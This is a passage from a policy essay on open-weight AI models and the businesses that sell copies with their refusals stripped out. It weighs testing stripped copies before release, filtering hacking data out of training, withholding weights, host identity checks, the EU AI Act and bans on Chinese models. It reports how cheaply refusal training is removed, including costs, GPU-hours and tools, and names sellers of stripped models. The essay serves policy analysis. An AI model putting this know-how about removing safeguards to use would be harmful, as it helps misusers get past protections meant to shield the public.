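Testing a model with its refusals removed gives much better evidence than measuring its refusal rate, because a determined buyer could get the stripped version. Such tests are still unusual. CAISI, for example, tested GLM-5.2 only with its trained refusals in place.

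The strongest objection is that a test measures a model at one point in time, but its weights stay public permanently, and people may later find better training methods or connect the model to better tools. OpenAI's researchers also admitted that their training data was limited, and that restoring the biology text they had filtered out might have made the model more capable. But they did not give rival open models the same hostile training, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

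Anthropic stripped GLM-5.3 for about $4,400, far less than the million-dollar budget, so any company that can train such a model can afford to strip a copy and test it. Training the copy to be more dangerous costs more, and companies could reserve that step for the most capable models.

Testing models before release would affect the businesses that sell stripped versions only if a bad result stopped a release. That would affect Abliteration.ai first, because it depends on large recent models. Muah.AI, which has used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, might not be affected at all.

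### Taking out the dangerous ability

Developers can also make a model less capable in a dangerous field before they publish it. In the formula, this lowers the harm from each misuser, including those with a stripped copy. Cutting the harm from each of the 850 people in the last row by a tenth would prevent $170,000 of harm, more than six times the additional harm that better refusals would prevent in the same market.

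In October 2026, Moonshot tried removing security material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model has the same base as Kimi K3 but received much more of the later training that rewards success at tasks, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. As Moonshot increased this training, it noticed the model getting better at exploiting security flaws. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks among the rewarded ones. Moonshot removed both from the version it planned to release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

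Moonshot then tested versions trained with and without the security material. Each had three attempts to turn recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel into working attacks, with the usual protections switched on. The version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version, trained without it, solved 81.0%.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
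| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the security material | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But it undid only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and an attacker would still succeed at about four tasks in five. Code that attacks a program has much in common with code that tests or repairs it, so a developer can't remove all of a model's ability to write attacks without making it worse at programming.

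Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which includes closed models. According to Maier, Moonshot also said K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

The comparison with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open-weight model, is a better guide to marginal risk. K3.1 Pro scored almost five points below DeepSeek's model without the security material and would have scored almost five points above it with the material. Removing the material may therefore have kept K3.1 Pro from raising the open-weight record on this test. Buyers of stripped models hardly had to wait for an alternative, because Abliteration.ai released its version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the day Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro.

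Somebody could restore the missing ability, though this would take more money and skill than stripping refusals. In the data-filtering research on biology, the biggest obstacle was a shortage of suitable text, but much material about software flaws is public. A company that sells hacking models to security testers would also have a lawful commercial reason to do the work and could spread the cost over many customers.

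The amount of training data a developer removes also matters. OpenAI used roughly half the usual amount of several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, and its researchers found no clear effect on the model's biology scores.

Removing hacking data would make Abliteration.ai's product somewhat less useful to security testers, some of whom do valuable work. It would barely affect companies that sell role-play or criminals who want scam emails.

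### Keeping the weights private

A developer can decline to publish the weights of a model that crosses a danger threshold. Withholding them works whether or not anyone knows how to remove the model's safeguards. The developer can also change its mind later, but nobody can recall published weights. When the US government judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a security concern in 2026, the company could withdraw access to it.

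But other developers may not respect the same threshold. AISI estimates that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking, so a company that keeps its weights private may delay the spread of such an ability by no more than that. That delay could still help a lot if defenders use the time well. A short hold, such as the two weeks for GLM-5.3, gives them much less time.

A closed model's abilities can also leak. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best answers from Anthropic's Fable. If he is right, keeping Fable's weights private did not stop some of its skill from reaching an open model. Thieves could also steal a closed model's weights.

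A fixed threshold also becomes harder to keep as models improve. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2025 that even small open models might reach the High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace. Developers would then have to stop publishing competitive models, find safeguards that survive tampering, or raise the threshold. Raising it might be justified if better defenses had made the same ability less dangerous. Otherwise, developers would be abandoning the rule as soon as it restricted what they could release.

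If every leading developer withheld its most capable models, stripped copies would gradually fall further behind them. Abliteration.ai would suffer most. Venice.ai could keep selling access to closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Many criminal resellers would be unaffected, since they rely on closed models and stolen accounts. Withholding open models would also deny them to people who never wanted to strip them.

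### The case for open release

Jensen Huang used his first post on X, on 24 July 2026, to promote an open letter supporting open-weight models. Microsoft organized the letter, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The first 25 signers included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 270 companies and organizations that had signed by 3 August. OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic did not sign.

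The letter's economic argument is that startups, universities and public institutions can build on an open model without training their own or paying high prices for every task. A customer can adapt the model, keep its data on its own machines and change hosts if prices rise. Because many companies can run the same model, they have to compete on price and service.

The signers admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses in an open model but may be unable to detect failures in a closed one. They want protections based on harms that have occurred.

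Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders may have more to gain from AI than attackers. He points out that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check software before releasing it, while skilled attackers could already break into almost any organization without AI. He also notes that AI tools for deceiving people have been available for years without transforming crime. Saxe accepts that attackers can make open models more useful by stripping their safeguards and training them further, but still thinks American companies should release more open models.

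This case is strongest for software flaws, because a defender who finds one first can fix it for everyone. It is weaker for fraud, where the target is a person, and for biology, where a vaccine or treatment can take far longer to develop than a software patch.

The comparison with open-source software is also imperfect. When volunteers find a flaw in an open program, its maintainers can release a fix that nearly every user wants. But people running stripped copies of an open model have no reason to install a better safeguard. Outside research may improve the next release, but it won't fix the copies that worry critics most.

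Waiting for demonstrated harm has the same weakness as Lambert's argument about GLM-5.3, because proof could arrive long after the weights are released. But if lawmakers treated the lack of evidence as proof of danger, they could ban almost any useful tool.

Several signers of the letter about open weights have a direct interest in the market for stripped models. Venice.ai sells access to them, Hugging Face and Ollama distribute them, and Andreessen Horowitz funded Dolphin. Their main business is much broader than this market, and signing the letter does not commit a company to hosting every altered version. Hugging Face, for example, could support open release and still remove models advertised for attacks.

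Developers should also apply marginal reasoning to the benefits. If several open models are nearly as good as a new one, releasing it adds little risk, but it also adds little benefit for hospitals, researchers and small companies. A model far ahead of the others would bring larger benefits and larger risks. The case for releasing it depends on how quickly defenders and lawful users could put it to use compared with criminals.

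### Duties for developers and hosts

Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to try removing the safeguards from their own models before release. If they succeed and the model is highly capable, he suggests considering a controlled release or none at all. He supports open models in general and wants researchers to build refusals that nobody can remove without ruining the model.

A pass-or-fail test of whether a model's safeguards can be removed would do little to distinguish between models, because researchers have removed them from every leading open model they have tried. The test would be more informative if developers reported how much the removal cost and what the stripped model could do. Hadley also wants tests to measure a model's willingness to answer harmful requests separately from how useful its answers are.

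His other proposal concerns downstream companies, including model hubs and firms that rent out computers. He thinks inference providers are especially well placed to check customers who use stripped models on a large scale. In the invented example, 350 people could misuse the model only through a host. If identity checks made half of them give up, the checks would prevent $350,000 of harm, more than refusal training prevents in the same market.

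Abliteration.ai could probably adapt to such a duty, because its intended customers are businesses that can prove who they are. It would still lose people attracted by a sign-up that asked only for an email address and a password. Venice.ai would have a harder time, because it promises privacy to millions of consumers and has advertised access without an account. Both companies would have to collect information that a hacker could steal. A role-play company that rents a model from a host might have to explain what its application does.

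The duty would not apply to people who run small models at home, so it would work best for models that need expensive machines, particularly if companies renting out GPUs had to make similar checks. Some customers of large models would still move to a host in another country. Criminal sellers would ignore the duty, but they would have fewer lawful suppliers.

Developers could impose some of these conditions through their licenses. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3's license requires certain companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. A developer could use such an agreement to forbid stripped versions or require customer checks. Large hosts with a reputation to protect would probably comply. But many of the role-play services that researchers examined ignored license terms. A developer would have to find violators and sue them.

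### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the European Union to prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. Developers who publish the weights under a free and open license are exempt from the documentation requirement but must still meet the other two.

That exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. A voluntary code of practice asks signatories to make their safeguards robust to attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. No public defense has yet been shown to reliably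 protect a model's refusals from such attacks. A strict reading of the code would therefore push developers to remove dangerous abilities or keep their most capable models closed.

The rules for people who modify models hardly affect strippers. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025, someone who alters a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the alteration uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Stripping uses far less. Anthropic needed about 2,200 GPU-hours for GLM-5.3. If each GPU made 10¹⁵ calculations a second, the total would be:

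2,200 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 8 × 10²¹ calculations

For an original model that took 10²⁵ calculations to train, the limit for modifiers would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴, more than 400 times as much. A volunteer using Heretic on a small model uses even less computing. The Act could therefore require a developer to spend months on safeguards without placing a comparable duty on someone who removes them the next day.

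A much lower computing threshold would cover people who strip safeguards from models, but also students, hospitals and small companies that fine-tune models for harmless purposes. Lawmakers could instead regulate the deliberate removal of safeguards, however much computing it takes. Venice.ai would then need to account for the Dolphin model it commissioned, and Abliteration.ai for every model it alters. Such a rule would be harder to enforce against volunteers who use pseudonyms, and a company could claim that it had only made a model better at writing fiction.

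Companies that build applications have separate duties under the Act, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. A companion service can do this cheaply without changing its model. The new European ban on tools that digitally undress people would have a greater effect on services that also generate pictures.

### Proposals on Chinese models

In July 2026 news organizations reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on the domestic use of Chinese open models. According to Tom's Hardware, the open letter that Huang promoted came out four days after reports that the idea had been revived. The letter does not mention China, but it asks policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also indicated that he did not support a ban and told journalists that "having more models is a good thing".

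Safety was only one of Washington's concerns. Besides the accusation about copying Fable, the White House claimed that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips. A ban might pressure Chinese developers over either complaint, even if it did little to reduce misuse.

The effect on American sellers of stripped models would be immediate. Both of Abliteration.ai's October models come from Chinese developers, so the company would have to find other models to strip. Venice.ai would lose its stripped version of GLM 4.7 Flash but could keep the Dolphin model, which is based on a French one. Hugging Face might have to block American users from Chinese models, which are the source of about half of new stripped uploads.

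Criminals would have little reason to obey the ban. They could download the same files from a foreign site or use a stripped Western model, since Heretic works on those too. Law-abiding defenders would give up more, including models like GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face's staff used to investigate the July break-in.

A rule based on a model's abilities would fit the safety concern better than one based on its country of origin. It would treat GLM-5.3 and an equally dangerous American model the same way, and would leave harmless Chinese models alone. But it would require agreement on tests and thresholds, which a government can avoid by banning models by nationality.

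In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and limiting exports of AI tools that find software flaws, according to AsiaOne. It is unclear whether publishing the weights of a general coding model would count as such an export. If it did, Chinese companies might have to keep models like GLM-5.3 closed or remove more of their hacking ability before release. Sellers of stripped models around the world would then lose some of the best new models to strip, whereas an American ban would mainly affect sellers in the United States.
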